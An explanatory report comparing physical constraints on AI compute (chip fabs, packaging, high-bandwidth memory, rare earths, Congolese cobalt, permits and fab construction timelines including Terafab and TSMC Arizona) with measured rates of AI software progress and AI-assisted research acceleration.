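# Physical bottlenecks to AI progress: chip factories, rare earths, Congolese minerals and permits compared with the pace of software

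## What AI computing power is made of, and how to recognise a bottleneck

AI computing power, or compute, is the capacity of computer chips to do the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, chips that perform enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Chips designed by the US company Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* by the research group Epoch AI.

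Each AI accelerator depends on a chain of mines, refineries, chip factories, memory plants, packaging lines and power supplies. Companies can improve AI software within months, but a new plant in that chain often takes years to build. How much this slows AI depends on which input runs short and how long it takes to get more of it.

### From ore to a running accelerator

Nvidia's B300, a leading accelerator of late 2025, begins as quartz. Refiners turn the quartz into extremely pure silicon. Wafer makers, the largest of which are the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, grow the silicon into crystals and slice them into thin discs called wafers. The chip also needs small amounts of many metals. Copper forms its wiring, a thin film of tantalum keeps the copper from leaking into the surrounding material, and some manufacturers use cobalt for the smallest connections.

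Industry can use these metals only after separation and refining, the chemical steps that turn ore into sufficiently pure metals or oxides. China is involved in much of this early part of the supply chain. It was the leading producer of 39 of the 77 mineral commodities that the US Geological Survey counted for 2023, according to the agency's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries*.

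Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, including yttrium, scandium and dysprosium, that are hard to separate from one another. Copper, cobalt and tantalum are often lumped in with them but are not rare earths, and USGS's *Mineral commodity summaries 2026* has separate chapters for all three. Rare earths also differ in where they are mined. China mined 270,000 tonnes of them in 2025, the United States 51,000 and Australia 29,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

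The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) matters for the other metals. USGS's *Cobalt* (2026) estimates that its mines produce about 73% of the world's cobalt, against 14% for Indonesia. IISD (2026), a sustainable-development institute, lists Congolese reserves of about 60 million tonnes of copper and 6 million tonnes of cobalt. Cobalt is mostly a by-product, meaning that another metal in the same ore pays for the mine. In its profile of cobalt, IISD (2026) traces 78% of supply to copper mining and 22% to nickel mining, so cobalt output depends more on the copper market than on cobalt's own price. A story about "Congolese rare earths" mixes up two supply chains, and an export ban in one does not affect the other.

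The wafers go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on them. Machines repeatedly deposit material on each wafer, pattern it with light and etch parts of it away, until the wafer carries rows of processors. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's most advanced production. The finest patterning depends on machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. The policy brief *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reports that one of these machines ships in 40 freight containers. It also reports that a modern fab can occupy hundreds of acres, and that it uses around five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day and up to as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

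Figures for fab capacity can overstate how many working chips a fab delivers. OECD's *The chip landscape* measures capacity in wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers a fab can process in a month. This measure does not account for yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The OECD also counts a fab as in production from its first trial wafers. A new fab can therefore appear in the statistics with a large capacity but deliver few working chips, because it is still in its ramp, the period in which it raises its volume and yield.

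A fast processor also needs fast access to data. Nvidia gets this from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Three companies supply it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on chip components.

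TSMC then sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the two kinds of chip. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the processor about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packages it about 8 weeks before.

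In a data centre, the accelerators use electricity, as do the networking, cooling and other equipment around them. Epoch AI puts the total at roughly twice the chips' rated power in *AI Chip Sales*, and at 2.5 times in its work on data-centre power. Worldwide, AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

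### The stock of chips and the yearly flow

News about chip supply nearly always concerns the flow, which is the number of new chips that arrive in a given period, but AI companies work with the stock, which is all the chips they already have. Suppose the stock is 100 chips and factories add 60 a year. After three years the stock is 280. If the factories had stopped at the start, the stock would have stayed at 100 instead of growing, and every model that ran on those chips would still run.

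Steady production also means that the stock grows by a smaller percentage each year. Adding 60 to a stock of 100 raises it by 60%, but adding 60 to a stock of 220 raises it by only 27%. To keep the stock growing at 60% a year, the factories would have to deliver 60, then 96, then 154.

The real proportions are close to this example. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock had tripled during that year. About 13 million of the 20 million were therefore sold in 2025. Adding another 13 million in 2026 would have increased the stock by two-thirds, which is much slower growth than tripling but still a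 lot of new compute.

Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023.

Some of the chips that companies have bought are not yet running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million were working at the end of 2025, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. With one quarter for installation and 16 weeks between fab and shipment, a stoppage at TSMC would take around seven months to show up in data centres.

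Chips also wear out or become uneconomic, so the stock would eventually shrink if none were added. Epoch AI gives a typical lifespan of 3 to 6 years and doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. This matters little for a stock this young, because chips from 2025 would last until 2028 even with a 3-year lifespan.

The number of chips also doesn't fully measure what they can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total compute grew 2.6 times over one recent year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

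### Three tests for a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output at a given moment, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. A B300 accelerator needs eight stacks of memory, so with 800 stacks TSMC can finish only 100 accelerators, even if it has processors for 500. Lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and getting usable output from it.

The better tests of whether an input is a bottleneck are whether output rises when more of it arrives, whether suppliers ration their buyers or only charge them more, and how long a shortage takes to ease. An input can have a high price or a dominant supplier without being a bottleneck.

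In late 2024, packaging limited the output of AI accelerators. TSMC raised its CoWoS packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and accelerator production grew until a shortage of memory limited it instead. After that, more packaging alone would have added little to output.

Epoch AI bases its diagnosis of a shortage in packaging and memory largely on market shares. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of advanced processors. The inference is fairly strong for packaging, because the estimate compares their use with what TSMC could produce, and idle lines would have lowered the share. It is weaker for memory, because Epoch AI divides by the size of the market in dollars. Hardly anyone outside AI buys HBM, so that share would have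 been high even in a glut. Better evidence of a memory shortage, which Epoch AI also notes, is that all three suppliers had effectively nothing left to sell and that large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Rationing determines which buyers go without. When AI took only 12% of advanced processor output, its buyers could outbid phone and PC makers. That kind of shortage makes AI more expensive and delays the production of other devices, such as phones.

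This option has since become more limited. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC's two most advanced chip generations and its packaging were in short supply, and that TSMC was adjusting how it divided them among customers. Nvidia and Apple still had the largest shares, and Amazon's chip unit had increased its share. That looks more like rationing than a simple price rise.

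The market for running AI models allocates capacity mostly by price. The hourly cost of renting an accelerator rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, grows about 10 times a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4 times. The demand figure is a rough proxy, since nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. If it is roughly right, the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones.

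Shortages of some inputs take much longer to relieve than others. According to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in a year, and the research firm TrendForce projects 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. A new fab typically takes two to four years to build.

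Supply can expand quickly and still fall short if demand grows faster. In October 2026, after that expansion, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in an interview in NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive* that her company still needed more packaging capacity.

### Four causes of delay

Two inputs can have the same lead time for different reasons, and who can shorten it depends on the reason. These reasons fall into four groups: physical processes, permits, export policy and commercial choices.

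Part of the wait comes from the manufacturing process. Each wafer goes through its steps one after another, and it is far easier to pay for more wafers at once than to speed up any one of them. New machines and better methods shorten the process, but only gradually.

Permits are a matter of law and administration, so a government can shorten permit delays without any new technology. VerWey argues that long reviews are part of why the United States builds fabs more slowly than its competitors, and that the special permits for chipmaking chemicals and gases can delay or even halt a plant. He also grants that these rules protect the public, so shortening the delays may mean giving up some of that protection.

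Export policy can cut supply even while every mine and refinery keeps working. The DRC banned cobalt exports from February through September 2025 (USGS, *Cobalt in November 2025*, 2026), and China has required export licences for several rare earths since April 2025. Governments can lift such measures as quickly as they impose them, so their duration is hard to forecast. Export restrictions sometimes free supply for other buyers. US controls, for example, closed the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory, which removed a major competitor for the stacks that American chip designers wanted.

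Commercial choices can also limit capacity. A company that fears a glut may decide not to build even when it has the site and the permits. Intel ran short partly because it had been scrapping tools, according to an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware. Buyers can make companies more willing to build by taking on some of the risk. Nvidia is providing billions of dollars in financing for new packaging capacity at the Taiwanese company SPIL, according to an unnamed executive in NDTV's report.

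One shortage can have several of these causes at once. Their delays run in parallel, so a faster permit saves no time if the fab would have waited just as long for its machines.

### The order of the judgement

Judging how far physical inputs hold back AI starts with the speed of software, because a three-year wait for a fab matters more when models improve greatly in the meantime. The next things to establish are how long a new fab takes to reach full output, how many extra chips companies can get from existing plants before it opens, and how much of the wait is due to permits.

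We need to trace gallium, germanium and the rare earths, where China dominates, separately from the Congolese metals. For both groups, we still need to check whether a shortage would stop production or only raise a cost that is already small.

After estimating the likely supply of chips, we can calculate how far AI research would get if the stock of chips stopped growing. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input (here, research effort) can replace another (compute). We consider the wider economy last, because a limit that barely slows research on existing chips may still slow the building of factories and mines.

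## Measuring how fast AI software improves

Forecasters mostly use three measures of progress in AI software: how difficult the tasks are that a model can complete, how much compute it needs to reach a given level of ability, and how much AI speeds up research by doing part of the work. These measures give very different results over the three years it may take to build a new fab. Only the compute measure can be compared directly with the supply of chips.

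### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as quickly as they can, and the average (geometric mean) of their successful times becomes the length of the task. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

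P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent spends on them. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. Their success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

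In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. By 2026 its tasks had become too short, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore added much longer tasks. It found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

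METR's update also tested the models on work that a computer can't score automatically, and they did worse on it. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer.

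The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. A bias that affects only the long tasks would change it. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, it has underestimated the length of those tasks, and horizons are growing faster than it reports.

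METR has also had the least data on long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the others. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

### Test tasks and real research

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too unlike real work for the horizons to mean much. A program scores them, no other people or agents are involved, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences, and its own research shows they matter. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests.

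OpenAI has since published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration*, which estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Applying METR's curve to these four numbers, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a rough horizon of 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in October. The horizon doubles about every five months, and the October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they gave agents harder tasks, the real doubling time is shorter than five months.

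The gap is larger at higher reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate both the level and the growth of real ability. The evidence that real ability is lower than forecast is strong, but the evidence that it grows more slowly is weaker because it covers only a few months at one company.

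Another check uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI estimates progress of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By that rule, horizons double every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. The rule itself comes from METR's horizons, so this check is not fully independent evidence for METR's figure.

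### Algorithmic efficiency and larger training runs

Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers estimate it by measuring how much compute a newer model needs to match an older one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a company can do nearly three times as much with the same chips after a year. This is close to the effect of tripling the stock of chips, as the world did in 2025.

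But some of that gain depends on having more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. In experiments on small models, the main inventions explained less than a tenfold gain, and other inventions in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run.

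A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5 times a year, while the gain for small models is at most 1.5 times a year. A company with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't automatically fall to the lower rate, because it could still do training runs of today's size, but it would lose the extra benefit that existing methods bring when runs get larger.

Both studies stop in 2023 and mainly concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. An estimate based on pretraining alone would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well its successive models predict text after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Mowshowitz credits nearly all of OpenAI's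 progress in that period to reasoning and to training after pretraining. Pretraining then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which learn to reason largely through reinforcement learning. A company that uses 2% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches half, the company can at most double it. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written after METR's January update, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown so far, but the argument still holds for later years.

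I have found no comparable yearly estimate for 2026, so the eight-month halving is best read as a historical rate.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI now does part of the research that improves it. METR examined this effect at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff, and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the capabilities index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR credits about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers that share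 very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

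Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR did publish its conclusion that it saw no significant evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It added that its view of these limits had changed several times during the assessment and that it wasn't confident in the result. The conclusion also covers only 12 months, much less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

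METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic's compute kept growing, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, so the finding doesn't show how fast the models would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right, since the spending also pays for staff, experiments and running agents.

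The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits well with a single jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On that reading, part of the doubling came from a one-time step to a bigger model. METR warns that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

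In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave a much higher estimate, about 12 times their productivity without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, with good reason. In an early-2025 trial described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. METR (2026) reported in February that the developers and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were dropping out of a follow-up experiment, so its estimate of the speedup could be far too low.

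Counts of code are more objective but hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026) calculates that the increase still implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

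Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model did score above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

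A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave AI more credit, saying in an interview that its help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). A measured index is better evidence than an interview remark, but the two are compatible if research is getting harder and AI's help is keeping progress steady.

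The difference between the companies may also be real. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or it may have had more catching up to do. A doubling at one company does not show that the whole field has doubled its speed.

AI research agents also need chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. So agents can make up for some missing chips, but a shortage would limit how many agents a company can run.

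### Converting a factory's lead time into doublings

If a fab takes 36 months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons double ten times before the fab is ready. Ten doublings multiply the horizon by 2^10, or 1,024. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Measure | Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10 | 1,024 |
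| Time horizon, rough fit to OpenAI's own research tasks | 5 months | 7.2 | about 150 |
| Time horizon, METR's 2025 estimate | 7 months | 5.1 | about 35 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 4.5 | about 23 |

Even a 10% error in METR's latest doubling time would put the first factor anywhere from about 550 to 2,200.

A horizon 1,024 times as long lets a model take on harder work, but it doesn't multiply the model's output by 1,024. The value of the longer horizon depends on how much of the work consists of long, well-specified tasks. On a task that a model already completes half the time, a longer horizon can at most double its success rate. To do more such tasks per day, the model has to run faster, use less compute per task or get more chips. The 23-fold gain in efficiency is more useful for comparing software with chips, because having about 23 times as many chips would have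 had the same effect.

The factor of 1,024 isn't a safe forecast of the horizon either. Multiplying 27 hours by 1,024 gives tasks of about 27,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person. METR has no tasks of that length and could hardly pay people to complete them. Progress could also be faster than the trend. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

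The trend also comes from a period when AI companies were rapidly adding chips. A forecaster who extends it through a chip shortage assumes that the shortage does not affect how fast software improves.

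## Timing a new chip factory, from site to full output

The 36 months in that calculation are a round figure. Past projects suggest that a new fab takes a little over two years from the start of design to production in Taiwan, and three to four years in the United States. Reaching full output takes another one to two years.

### The steps and their order

A company first chooses a site. According to VerWey, it looks for a large plot of land, low earthquake risk, dependable water and electricity, skilled workers, good transport and space for suppliers. Engineers design the fab while the company applies for permits. Builders then put up the outer shell and fit out the cleanroom, a hall with filtered air that keeps dust off the wafers.

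Once the cleanroom is ready, technicians install the production machines, which the industry calls tools, and connect them to power, water, gases and chemicals. Engineers then qualify the line by running test wafers until it reliably makes chips that meet the specification. Customers also have to qualify their own designs on it. In the last stage, called the ramp, the factory increases production to full output.

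A large new fab can have a 40,000-square-metre cleanroom with 2,000 tools, according to a talk by Herbert Blaschitz reported in Semiconductor Digest. Blaschitz is an executive at Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. Each tool needs about 50 connections, which implies 100,000 in total, though the magazine gives the total as over 50,000. Builders also need 83,000 tons of steel, 5,600 miles (9,000 km) of cable and 30–40 million hours of work.

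Such a fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building. A company can therefore put up an empty building for 20–30% of the total cost and buy the tools once it has customers.

TSMC's second Arizona fab will take at least 18 months to go from finished building to volume production, if the company keeps to its schedule. TSMC finished the structure in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). In October 2026 it was still moving in tools, and it plans to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

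Design can overlap with construction. Exyte's schedule, published in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, allows 14 to 20 months for design and permits in the United States but starts construction in month 14. Up to six months of design can continue while builders work on the foundations. In Taiwan, design and permits take 6 to 13 months and construction starts in month 6.

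A company can also order its tools before it has a building, and a newcomer may have to. The analyst Stacy Rasgon estimates that a new customer waits a couple of years for one of ASML's machines (Jacobs 2026, *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*).

Other steps have to happen in order. Technicians can't install tools in a dusty hall, and engineers can't measure the yield of a process until wafers have gone through all of it. If they find a fault, they have to change a setting and wait for new wafers to go through. Companies partly get around this by dividing a site into phases, so that one phase makes chips while builders work on the next.

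Blaschitz also recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model of the fab before construction starts. This can reveal clashes between pipes, cables and tools, but he gives no figure for the time it saves.

### What the averages include

The largest dataset comes from VerWey's study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, 682 days passed between the start of construction and the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. China took 701 days, the Americas 736 and Southeast Asia 781.

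The United States became slower at building fabs over those three decades. Its average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan's rose only from 610 to 642. Over the same period, the number of new fabs per decade fell from 55 to 22 in the US and rose from 14 to 95 in China.

VerWey partly blames permits, but he measures from the start of construction, so permits needed before building can't have caused the extra 253 days. Later permits, labour, more complicated fabs or companies pausing their projects may have contributed. The average for the last decade also covers only 22 fabs, so one fab that takes 2,000 days longer than the others raises it by about 90 days.

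Exyte puts the total for Taiwan at 19 months, including design and permits. This seems at first to contradict VerWey's average for Taiwan in the 2010s, which is 21 months for construction and start-up alone.

| | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits before construction starts (Exyte) | 6 months | 14 months |
| Construction (Exyte) | 13 months | 24 months |
| Total (Exyte) | 19 months | 38 months |
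| Construction start to production, 2010–2020 (VerWey) | 21 months | 30 months |

The two sources probably measure to different endpoints. Exyte's schedule ends when the fab can start making wafers, because the builder's job is largely done by then. VerWey uses the recorded start of production, which may come after months of qualification. Exyte also describes a typical project, while VerWey's average includes projects that stalled. The gap between their figures is similar in both countries, eight months in Taiwan and six in the United States.

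The best estimate of the whole wait combines Exyte's figure for the time before construction with VerWey's figure for the time after it. The total is 27 months in Taiwan and 44 in the United States.

By Exyte's figures, faster permits before construction would close less than half of the gap between the US and Taiwanese schedules. The US schedule is 19 months longer, but only eight of those months fall before construction starts, and they include design as well as permits. The other 11 months come from slower building. Blaschitz points to round-the-clock work in Taiwan and to crews who build fabs all the time.

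VerWey's sample makes new fabs look faster than they are because it leaves out abandoned projects and any fab that was not in production by December 2020. A fab started in January 2019 could be included if it reached production in 20 months, but not if it took 30. Size may also affect how long a fab takes. Taiwan's largest fabs, with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 731 days on average, although there were only a handful of them.

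The sample also leaves out expansions of existing sites, which Samsung and TSMC often choose instead of new sites. An expansion can use roads, power lines and staff that are already there, so it should usually be faster. The averages would therefore be too long for a company that already has a large site with room to grow.

### The ramp, and what TSMC's chief executive said about it

C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". By his account, full output comes three to five years after construction starts. He was answering an analyst's question about Terafab, the chip complex that Elon Musk's companies are planning in Texas.

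Wei had an interest in making a rival's plan sound difficult, but he gave the same estimate of two to three years when analysts asked about TSMC's own shortage, where a shorter one would have pleased customers and investors. The estimate is consistent with the 27 months for Taiwan but well below the 44 months for the United States.

Suppose a fab will eventually process 30,000 wafers a month, and 80% of its chips will work. Early in the ramp, it processes 10,000 wafers a month and only half of the chips work. It is then processing a third of its planned wafers but producing only about a fifth of its planned working chips. If output rises steadily from zero to full over 18 months, the fab makes as many working chips in that time as it would in nine months at full output.

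TSMC can shorten part of this timeline by bringing a process it has already mastered elsewhere. It plans to make 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona fab, and it has made them in volume since late 2022. A newcomer has to master the process as well as build the factory.

### Terafab's schedule

Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla want Terafab to make processors and memory and package them in the same complex. Rasgon points out that the industry usually separates these kinds of manufacturing because each has its own process steps. According to Jacobs, Musk has spoken of starting with about 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reaching a million.

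Work on the site in Grimes County has begun, but reports give different start dates. Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026) described finished concrete foundations in late September. The Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, dates the start of the first phase to October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* reports that the construction window opened on 1 December and that the county was still reviewing permits. The dates may refer to different parts of the site.

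The companies aim to begin mass production in the third quarter of 2028, according to the Russian news report *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026). They plan to make a first working test chip at a research site in Austin in May or June 2027. SpaceX started building that site in April 2026, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

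Under Terafab's target, mass production would start in the third quarter of 2028, about two years after the first foundations. That is possible by the world average of 22 months but fast for the United States, where fabs in the 2010s took 30 months. At the US pace, Terafab would start production in spring 2029 and reach full output in 2030 or 2031. The construction window also runs until the end of 2028, a few months past the target, although builders could still be working on one part of the factory while another makes chips.

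The $16.8 billion announced for the first phase is less than Exyte's figure for a single leading-edge fab. SpaceX mentions $55 billion, and possibly up to $119 billion, in its application to the county. A first phase of this size could make a useful number of chips, but it seems unlikely to pay for anything close to Musk's long-term target.

Experienced partners could reduce the risk. Intel joined the project in April. In October, Wei confirmed that TSMC was in talks about the project and might sublease part of the complex, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Musk has said that his own companies will build and run the fab, though Origo adds that he hasn't ruled out renting parts of it to TSMC. A building that TSMC ran with its own process and staff could probably ramp up much faster than the rest.

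### TSMC in Arizona and Intel in Ohio

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first fab entered volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). That took four years or more, longer than the 44-month estimate for a US fab. TSMC was working in a new country, with new crews and suppliers, and partly during the pandemic, so the delay can't be attributed entirely to one cause.

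The second fab is going better. In April 2026 TSMC planned volume production for the second half of 2027, and in October it narrowed this to the third quarter, slightly ahead of its earlier schedule. Wei said in April that the company had gained a lot of experience in Arizona and was more confident than a year before. Strong demand has also given TSMC a reason to hurry, so experience explains only part of the improvement.

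TSMC began building its third Arizona fab in April 2025 and is due to complete it between 2028 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. Export policy may also affect the timing. In 2025 Taiwan passed a law that bars TSMC from using its most advanced process abroad. The company expects to introduce a newer process, A14, in Taiwan in 2028. Only then could it legally make the chips planned for the third Arizona fab, so finishing the building much earlier would have limited value.

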